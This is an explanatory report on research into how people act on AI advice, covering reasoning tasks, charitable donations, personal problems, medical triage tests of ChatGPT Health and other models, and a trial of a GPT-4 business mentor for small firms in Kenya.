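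People can also think highly of an AI adviser without changing their decisions much. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

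A simple explanation for the similar results with AI and human advisers is that their advice was almost the same. When they suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. The experiment also had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect. Its results are compatible with AI advice having lowered donations by about £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

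In a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

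In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some may have said so out of politeness or misremembered, and suggestions such as trying a new recipe are easy to follow. The 16-point gap between the groups is better evidence than either group's rate alone that people take AI advice on personal problems seriously.

Following the advice didn't make participants measurably happier than the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. General well-being is an imprecise measure of whether advice was good, since a sound decision to see a dentist might not improve anyone's mood. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful messages before participants saw them. The trial is therefore evidence about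 how readily people act on ordinary advice, but it can't show what happens when the advice gets worse.

### Why the results differ so much

The percentages differ partly because they measure different things. Shaw and Nave counted answers that matched the chatbot's, Choi and colleagues measured how far portfolios moved, and Luettgau and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing. The experiments also put people in very different situations.

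| Experiment | Did people state their own choice first? | What advice did they get? | What was at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | No | About half wrong, with tempting errors | No payment for accuracy |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No | Nearly all wrong | Nothing, or 10 cents a question |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Two reasonable portfolios with different risks | A bonus of up to 30,000 won |
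| Maier and colleagues | Yes | Whatever the AI or human adviser suggested | A chance of winning £97 to split |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | Ordinary advice, with a filter for harm | A problem of their own |

People who had already chosen tended to stay close to their choice. In the donation experiment, what people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they gave afterwards. Someone who asks an assistant "What should I do?" before forming a view has no earlier choice to stay close to, so the advice may influence them more. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because none of these experiments randomly varied whether people chose first.

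People often follow wrong AI advice even when they can check it. Anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding the two prices, yet people followed four in five wrong answers to problems of this type. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI that was helpful at first and then deceptive. They could check its answers against the video. The share who asked the AI and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones.

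Studies disagree on whether people are more careful with AI advice when more is at stake. Small payments made people more careful in both sets of laboratory experiments, but Luettgau and colleagues found no detectable link between how much was at stake and whether people said they followed the advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. Stakes may still matter outside the laboratory, since the researchers didn't assign the problems at random, and people with serious ones may have received more useful advice or had fewer alternatives.

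The fall in accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% was measured on tasks chosen because the AI fails on them, so it overstates the harm AI would do to people's accuracy in ordinary use. It is better evidence of how people respond to a wrong answer, although they might respond differently when errors are rare. They might notice a rare error because it looks odd beside many good answers, or miss it because they have stopped checking.

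### What happens when the assistant gets worse

If the chatbot's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% without people noticing, and they consulted and followed it as before, their own accuracy would fall by roughly 8 points, according to the formula from Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The loss would be limited partly because people left the chatbot closed almost half the time. In the second experiment, people who opened it at least twice and had no time limit got 80.0% right when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. The same drop in the chatbot's accuracy would lower theirs by about 12 points, so the people who rely most on an assistant would lose the most accuracy.

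*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested how people respond when an AI assistant gets much worse partway through a task. In each round, participants made a choice on their own, then a final choice with the AI's help. After the researchers made the AI worse at the end of round 20, the share of good final choices fell from about 70% to 21% in the next five rounds, and recovered only to 33% in the five after that. Participants' unaided first choices were about as good as before, so the decline came from what they did once they had the AI's help. Making a choice first evidently doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it when the advice is bad. Of the 48 people whose recovery the researchers assessed individually, only four got back to at least 90% of their earlier level.

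The partial recovery suggests that people can adjust to a severe drop in advice quality if they encounter it repeatedly within a short session. Someone choosing a pension or deciding whether to see a doctor gets far fewer chances to adjust, and a smaller drop would be harder to notice.

People are better at rejecting advice when its weakness is visible. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. Users don't get this warning from a weaker model that still writes fluent, plausible explanations.

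In the pension experiment, the aggressive and conservative portfolios came from two models made by the same company, using the same table of products. Choi and colleagues didn't tell participants which model had produced their advice. A saver advised to put 60% into high-risk products could not have known that the other model would have recommended 20%.

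## Medical advice and the decision to seek care

When Rakesia Wilson, the assistant principal, asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor or monitor an ailment, she is asking for triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means rating a problem as less urgent than it is, which can delay treatment. Over-triage means rating it as more urgent, which can send people to a doctor or an emergency department unnecessarily.

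In the reasoning and pension experiments, the researchers supplied all the facts, but patients have to supply their own, often without knowing which ones matter. Medical advice can therefore go wrong because the patient left out something important.

### A randomized study with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much gets lost this way. LLMs, or large language models, are the networks behind AI assistants. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms.

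In late 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of these scenarios, decided what to do and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario directly.

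| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | A little under half | About 43% |

The control group's figure for naming a condition is an estimate based on its odds of doing so, which were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at deciding what to do.

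The fall from about 95% to under 35% is large, but people can make the right decision about seeking care without naming the condition. The models alone got that decision right only 56% of the time on average. Someone who passed on every detail and copied the model's recommendation would have beaten the control group by about 13 points. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was, so on average the chatbots neither increased nor corrected people's tendency to delay.

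Which model people used made surprisingly little difference to how well they did. When tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 16 points more often than Llama 3. But the reported test statistics imply that each model's users finished within about two points of the control group, so GPT-4o's users can't have been much more than three points ahead of Llama 3's. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments, a 16-point gap between chatbots would have changed users' scores by roughly 6 to 10 points. In those experiments, the chatbot could read the whole problem and gave one clear answer. When less of a model's advice reaches users, the model's quality has less effect on their decisions.

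### Where the advice got lost

During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 91% to 99% when given the full scenario. About 26 percentage points were lost before or during the chatbot's reply, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which made a broad answer less likely.

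Doctors take a history by asking the patient questions until they have the information they need. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that gives a model a finished case description doesn't measure how well the model can take a history.

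The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

Even when the right suggestion appeared, users had trouble picking it out. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

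Ordinary tests of the models would have missed most of this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions even when their users scored below 20% on scenarios involving the same conditions. When the researchers replaced the human participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult.

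The study was limited to scenarios about common conditions, and its participants were not in pain or frightened. All three models it tested are also far behind current ones. A newer model would probably do better when given the full scenario, but that alone wouldn't make a user mention a symptom or recognise the most important sentence in a long reply.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began the test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's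 race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already rated the cases using clinical guidelines. The table covers the half of the cases that had one correct answer. The other half had two acceptable answers.

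| Correct answer | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor in a few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor in 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

By the physicians' ratings, ChatGPT Health sent some patients to the emergency department unnecessarily, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it sent no one there without an emergency. Of the 160 responses for patients rated "24–48 hours", 35 must have sent the patient to the emergency department, because that is the only higher level.

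The 51.6% represents 33 of 64 responses to only two scenarios. In one, a patient with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours, and an inhaler had only partly helped. In the other, a patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In all 33 responses, 28 for asthma and five for ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

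All five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the scenario included blood test results. ChatGPT Health identified the condition, in one response calling it "early or mild", but treated the patient's other results as reassuring. Without the blood tests, it recommended the emergency department all 16 times. More information can apparently make advice worse if some of it is reassuring, although five errors on one scenario don't establish a general pattern.

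After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right, which meant it had under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%, across all six emergencies. Both this figure and the 52% for the original two depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss. ChatGPT Health did well when symptoms were dramatic but badly when the danger was in how the illness would progress, which is also when a patient is most likely to be unsure and ask.

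The 960 responses are also less evidence than they seem, because most of the variations barely changed the answers, as the same referee pointed out in the peer-review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper. The main exception was a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. In cases with two acceptable answers, this increased the share of responses that differed from the baseline answer to 13%, up from 3%. Nearly all of the changes stayed within the acceptable range, so they are better evidence that the tool was suggestible than that it was unsafe.

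Users couldn't have spotted the tool's errors from its stated confidence, which averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. Even that small difference disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same case.

The team also tested a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It never appeared in 10 of the 14 cases involving such thoughts. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts are better evidence that the alerts are inconsistent than that they are inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 when the patient hadn't, and one or two scenarios account for nearly all the appearances in each group.

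### Critics and later models

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test's design was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

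In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked how much the format matters. They ran the basic version of each of the 60 cases through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia. They changed the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Two AI judges converted free-text answers into letters. The table shows the results for the four case versions behind the 52% figure, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis.

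| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of these four basic versions, or 25%, so the results don't show that the later models were better. They do weaken the claim that a more natural format would have fixed the problem, since the most natural format had the highest under-triage rate. An earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, using a different asthma case, found the opposite. Three models recommended emergency care every time in free text, but chose the emergency letter only 0% to 24% of the time.

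The advice in the free-text answers matters more than the under-triage rate. None of the under-triaged answers told the patient to wait more than 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges scored this as "24–48 hours" because they had instructions to ignore conditional advice. A patient who followed the models' advice correctly would lose little time.

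Patients might not follow the advice correctly. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for medical chatbots, gives the example of a reply about dizziness that combines self-care advice, a warning about when to seek urgent care and a request for more information. A reader could easily be left unsure what to do now. About 60% of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test made urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report, and Bean and colleagues' participants were bad at making this kind of judgement.

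The researchers also disagree about the right answer for the asthma patient. A physician who audited the later test didn't think the patient clearly needed an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians thought the patient did, and cited guidelines that treat this patient's raised carbon dioxide and weak breathing as signs of approaching respiratory failure. Their case is stronger for the version of the patient's description that includes those measurements than for the one without. If the auditor is right about both versions, 28 of the 33 responses counted as missed emergencies should not have been.

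Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the error rates they measured are probably a lower limit, because real patients describe their problems less clearly than a doctor writing a test case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients can also answer an assistant's questions. The Oxford results support Ramaswamy and colleagues, since the models in that study could ask questions and users still did worse than the models alone. But those models date from 2024, and a newer assistant that asks better questions could change the result.

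Other tests with written cases have produced conflicting results. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave ten cases to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service. Both AI models recognised all five emergencies, while the symptom checker missed one. But *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese cases, found that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for warning signs. Most of these tests use so few cases that the choice of cases can easily determine which system looks safe.

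### From written cases to patients

Newer studies with users have mostly measured something other than triage. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment in set steps. The study was offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about equally safe. This suggests that an assistant can get more of the information it needs from users, but these people had already decided to see a doctor.

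Two trials address the Oxford question more directly. One, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compared DeepSeek with a search engine for diagnosing common illnesses and deciding on care. The other, from the Lahore University of Management Sciences, is testing an interface designed to fix incomplete descriptions and misread advice, the two failures that Bean and colleagues identified.

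Written cases can show what an assistant recommends given certain facts, and role-play can show how closely users' decisions follow the recommendation. But people in role-play experiments are pretending to be ill, so even a perfect experiment of this kind couldn't show whether using the assistant delays patients' care, or whether the delay harms them. Only a study of patients could show that, and researchers would have to give only some of them access to the assistant, then follow both groups until they knew what had been wrong with each person and when treatment began.

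Studies of digital triage tools are hard to do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, and all of the tools in them followed fixed rules instead of using machine learning. One study recruited 4,456 people but could assess safety for just 126 of them.

Surveys cover real patients but rely on what they say the advice changed. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* reports a survey by the insurance marketplace eHealth in which 37% of people who used AI for health said its advice had led them not to get care, and 30% said it had led them to get it. The 37% is much higher than the 14% in Gallup's poll, which covered only 30 days, but it too presumably includes people who skipped care they didn't need.

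### Delay against needless visits

Under-triage is usually the worse mistake, but an assistant could avoid it entirely by sending everyone to the emergency department. How far it should lean that way depends on the costs. Let D be the harm from delay if the problem is an emergency, V the cost of a needless trip, and p the chance that it is an emergency. Going is better on average when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × V, or:

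p > V / (V + D)

If a delay would do 99 times as much harm as a needless trip, anyone with more than a 1% chance of an emergency should go. If the needless trip would do twice as much harm, perhaps because the patient has no insurance, the threshold rises to about 2%. The threshold should be very low for ketoacidosis because the harm from delay grows quickly.

Some of ChatGPT Health's over-triage looks reasonable by this test. Of the 35 responses that unnecessarily recommended the emergency department, 22 concerned sudden weakness on one side of the face. The physicians had written the case as Bell's palsy, which is usually temporary, but the same symptom can mean a stroke. In another case, the physicians thought a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding could safely monitor it at home, but ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 31 of 32 responses. Many doctors would probably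 prefer to see that patient once.

Needless appointments still add up, because minor problems are so common. Suppose 1,000 people ask about their symptoms, and 20 have an emergency while 500 need no care. At the rates in the Mount Sinai test, the assistant would tell about 10 of the 20 that they could wait a day or two, and about 320 of the 500 that they should see a doctor. The delays would do more harm overall only if each one, on average, was worse than 32 needless appointments. That is plausible for ketoacidosis, but less so for a mild asthma attack that someone was already treating.

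Needless visits can also delay care for other people. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* covers 2,274 adults who walked into an emergency department and rated their own urgency with a non-chatbot app. The app rated 43% of them "very urgent", while professionals gave 14% that rating. A department that relied on the app would have had about three times as many people at the front of the queue, and the sickest patients might have waited longer.

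This trade-off also makes a weaker assistant hard to detect by counting missed emergencies. A provider that switched to a less capable model could keep that number constant by instructing the model to be more cautious. The model would then send more people to the doctor needlessly, and patients may never recognise this as a mistake because the doctor tells them they are fine.

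## Business advice to small firms in Kenya

Business owners who act on an assistant's advice have to live with the results, unlike people who play a patient in an experiment. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave about half of 640 small business owners in Kenya an AI assistant and tracked everyone's revenues and profits.

The experiment ran from May to November 2023. The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. The owners ran food stalls, clothes shops, farms and internet cafés, and their profits averaged about 19,600 Kenyan shillings a month, roughly 120 US dollars. After three surveys, the researchers chose 322 owners at random to receive the assistant, then surveyed everyone four more times over about two months.

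Owners used the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4, through WhatsApp. Its system prompt contained instructions to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to carry out.

The other 318 owners received links to free business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, and only one owner in the experiment mentioned them when describing changes to the business. The control group therefore shows roughly what owners would have done anyway. For some, that may have included asking ChatGPT, since 36% of the sample said before the experiment that they used it at least once a week.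 (The researchers' own later article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, puts the share who had never used any such tool at 80%, and the two figures can't both be right.)

### Gains for some owners, losses for others

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on profits. In the surveys after its introduction, owners who had it made an average of 25,987 shillings a month, compared with 25,699 for those who didn't.

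The researchers then split the sample at the median of past performance. In the version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, low performers with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than low performers without it, while high performers with it may have done over 15% better than those without. On an index combining weekly and monthly revenue and profit, the assistant's effect was more than 0.20 standard deviations lower for low performers than for high performers.

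The table shows how strong the evidence is for each result. The estimates and intervals come from the 2024 revision, where the gap was 0.27 standard deviations. The p-values come from the published version and are adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

| | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Corrected p-value |
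|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

The loss among low performers is smaller than the gain among high performers, but the evidence for it is stronger. The 2024 revision equated −0.09 standard deviations with a fall of about 8%, so the confidence interval for low performers runs from roughly 3% to 13% worse. For high performers it runs from about 2% worse to 30% better, and it is wider partly because a few very successful businesses make their average noisy. The result for all owners rules out the large gains found in some earlier studies of AI at work, but it doesn't show that the average effect was zero, and a modest gain is still possible.

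Owners reported all the revenues and profits themselves. Those with the assistant might have exaggerated their success to please the researchers, which could account for some of the high performers' gain but not for the low performers' loss. The researchers found no detectable effect on a list of management practices that included record-keeping. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the loss, that the assistant taught struggling owners to keep better records and they discovered they had been earning less than they thought.

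Differences between subgroups are often due to chance, because splitting the data in enough ways will eventually produce one. Otis and colleagues registered three splits in advance: past performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only past performance showed a clear difference. If the assistant had affected everyone equally, the chance of a difference this strong in at least one of the three splits would have been about 3%.

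A harder objection is that the result depends partly on the scale used for the index. The researchers had also registered versions on a log-like scale, which emphasises percentage changes, and their results were weakest on that scale. They argue that it gives far too much weight to owners who reported no sales or profits in a given period. Their argument is reasonable, but the finding is still somewhat less secure than it appears from the p-values.

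They also used machine learning to predict the assistant's effect on each owner, then split the owners into two halves by predicted effect. The assistant lowered performance by 0.27 standard deviations in the half with the worse predicted effects and raised it by 0.35 in the other half. High performers were 34 percentage points more common in the half that gained. This implies that about a third of the owners in the half that lost had been high performers, so past performance only roughly predicts who is harmed.

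### Similar advice, different choices

Low and high performers used the assistant in much the same way. Among those who used it, low performers sent 18.7 messages on average and high performers 15.5, and the median owner in each group received 15 suggestions. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict an owner's group from the owner's questions. It was right 49% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 52% of the time. It did no better with the assistant's answers.

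Both groups also acted on the advice. Words in the assistant's answers to an owner tended to appear later in that owner's description of changes to the business, even after the researchers accounted for words in the owner's questions.

Low and high performers carried out different suggestions. Among low performers, 41% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 53% of those with it. High performers showed no such increase. Instead, the assistant led them to use about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", when describing their changes, which suggests the changes were specific to their own businesses. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café on the assistant's advice, and another found a different source of power for blackouts. A car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.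 By contrast, one low performer described only discounts, packaging and painting the shop as advertising.

A discount can cost a small shop more than it brings in. Otis and colleagues reproduce a conversation between an AI assistant and a low-performing milk seller who had raised his prices after his supplier did, and was losing customers. The assistant suggested offers such as a free litre with every ten and "buy one get one free", but never asked what a litre cost him. If, for example, he bought milk at 50 shillings a litre and sold it at 60, he would normally make 100 shillings on ten litres. Giving away an eleventh would cut that to 50, and he would lose 40 on each "buy one get one free" sale. The assistant also suggested that he make cheese, even though he had told it that customers didn't like his new dairy products.

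A high-performing owner of a fast-food stall near a minibus terminus received equally general suggestions, including unusual dishes and a loyalty scheme, but challenged them. The owner objected that new dishes would raise prices for customers on low incomes, and that passengers passing through might give misleading feedback. The assistant then suggested cheaper ways to vary the menu and asking regular customers for feedback instead. The owner tried one special meal, which did fairly well, before asking whether to replace the whole menu. The two conversations show that owners can use similar advice differently, although the researchers don't report what happened to either business's profits.

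Discounts and advertising presumably suit some businesses and not others, since 55% of high performers without the assistant also mentioned them, a slightly higher share than among low performers who had it. The researchers didn't assign suggestions at random, so they can't show that discounts and advertising caused the losses.

Otis and colleagues first gave a different explanation, arguing in a February 2024 draft that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. They scored each question by how much more it resembled one from a business in serious trouble than one from a business with few problems. A question from a shop owner facing bankruptcy scored high, and one from someone with 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion scored low. Low performers' questions were harder on average, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.10 when the researchers compared owners).

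Otis et al. had revised the paper by August 2024, and Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, reported that its interpretation had changed significantly. The revision added an analysis of the assistant's answers and of the changes owners said they had made. The groups differed more clearly in the changes they reported than in the questions they asked, so the new explanation fits the evidence better, but it doesn't rule out the old one. A model's failure to distinguish two sets of questions doesn't show that they were equally difficult, and a struggling business may have fewer good options whatever its owner asks.

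The researchers looked for evidence of both explanations after finding the split in performance. None of the seven possible mechanisms they had registered in advance, including innovation and time management, showed a clear effect once they corrected for the number of tests. The evidence that the assistant hurt low performers is therefore stronger than the evidence about why it did.

### Why average quality can hide harm

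A provider that checked only the average effect in Kenya would have concluded that the assistant was harmless. In their article for managers, the researchers recommend looking for differences in who adopts a tool, what users ask and receive, and what happens after they act. In their experiment, only the last of these would have revealed the harm, and an AI provider rarely sees its users' financial records.

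Scoring the answers would probably have missed the problem too. Nobody rated how well each suggestion suited the business that received it, so "similar advice" here means similar text. Cutting prices can be sound for a shop with wide margins but ruinous for the milk seller, so the quality of the advice depends partly on who receives it and whether they can tell when it doesn't apply. Users in the Oxford medical study also had trouble picking out the right suggestions.

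Owners' ability to judge suggestions affects how much they would lose if an assistant got worse. Suppose an assistant offers ten suggestions, five that would raise profits by 10% and five that would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks one at random gains nothing on average, while an owner who can recognise a good suggestion gains 10%. If a cheaper model then produces only three good suggestions in ten, the owner who picks at random loses 4% on average. The other owner still gains 10%, because they can pick one of the three good suggestions. The average across the two owners falls by only two percentage points, even though the owner who picks at random is four points worse off.

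Otis and colleagues didn't vary the assistant's quality, so this is a prediction rather than a finding. In practice, a good judge of advice would lose something too, if only the time spent sorting through more bad ideas. But skilled users' experience of a weaker assistant shouldn't be taken as typical, because they may hardly notice a change that is costing other people money.

A general warning doesn't solve the problem. The owners in Kenya received such a warning, and low performers still did worse. The milk seller needed something more specific, such as a question about his costs before the assistant suggested a discount.

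### Whether the pattern recurs

In some other settings, the least skilled workers have gained the most from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14% on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while experienced and highly skilled agents barely changed. Support agents have a narrow job and can often use a suggested reply as it stands, so the assistant can make up for a lack of skill. The Kenyan owners had to decide which of about two dozen suggestions were worth money and effort, and the benefit of AI advice may depend on their skill in making that choice.

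GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current assistant would probably give better advice. How much this would help low performers depends on whether the assistant learned enough about each business to leave out suggestions that would hurt it. The system prompt in Kenya included an instruction to find out about the business first, but in the two published conversations the assistant usually went straight to a list of suggestions. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something likely to benefit the overwhelming majority of people. He also said there was some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap in expertise.

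The follow-up was also short. Advertising costs money immediately but may bring in customers later, so some of the low performers' losses could have been investments that hadn't yet paid off. The assistant's effect might be better after a year than after two months, or worse if owners kept cutting prices.

Later studies haven't settled whether the pattern recurs. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports that students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage scored 67.6% on a business plan, compared with 60.5% for those who didn't. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), the comparison group had 16 students, and a better plan may not lead to a more profitable business. *Can AI Mentoring Build Durable Skills?* (Balmaceda, Åstebro and colleagues, 2026) addresses the explanation for the Kenyan results more directly by studying AI mentoring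 for entrepreneurs, with a focus on "filtering capacity".

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* describes a farming competition in which researchers ran a plot on decisions from ChatGPT-4o. The plot had above-average yields and finished in the top third. This is encouraging about the quality of the advice, but it was a single plot. The researchers also gave the model data on soil, weather and past performance, and used its decisions throughout the growing season, so the result provides little evidence about farmers who describe their own problems and choose which advice to follow.

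Larger trials with farmers should provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* registers a trial of Farmer.Chat, an AI adviser for smallholders, in 600 Kenyan villages, which will measure yields and household income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a trial of the same adviser in 317 villages, due to run until the end of 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes a trial in 240 Nigerian villages in which all the farmers get access to an AI tool, so it will probably show more about how to explain risk than about whether AI advice is better than none. To test the earlier Kenyan result, researchers would have to report yields and income separately for farmers who were already struggling, since an average gain could again hide a loss among them.

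## Strategic recommendations and executives' forecasts

Managers of larger companies ask AI assistants whether to compete on quality or price, or how a market will develop, and their decisions can tie up money for years. Two studies in *Harvard Business Review*, a magazine for managers, suggest that assistants handle such questions badly. One tested strategic recommendations and the other forecasts of a share price.

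### The same strategy for almost every company

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, made seven leading models choose between opposed strategies. The models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers ran 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. (A social media post in IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* puts the number at 30,000.)

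The researchers tested seven choices, which they call tensions. Almost all the models preferred offering something distinctive (differentiation) to competing on low cost. They nearly always preferred technology that helps workers (augmentation) to technology that replaces them (automation), and they preferred long-term strategies to short-term ones. The other tensions were competition or collaboration, central or local control, radical or gradual change, and exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing strengths. *AI Strategy Consulting*, from the University of Duisburg-Essen, reports that only the last of these clearly divided the models, with ChatGPT tending to favour exploring and others leaning towards exploiting.

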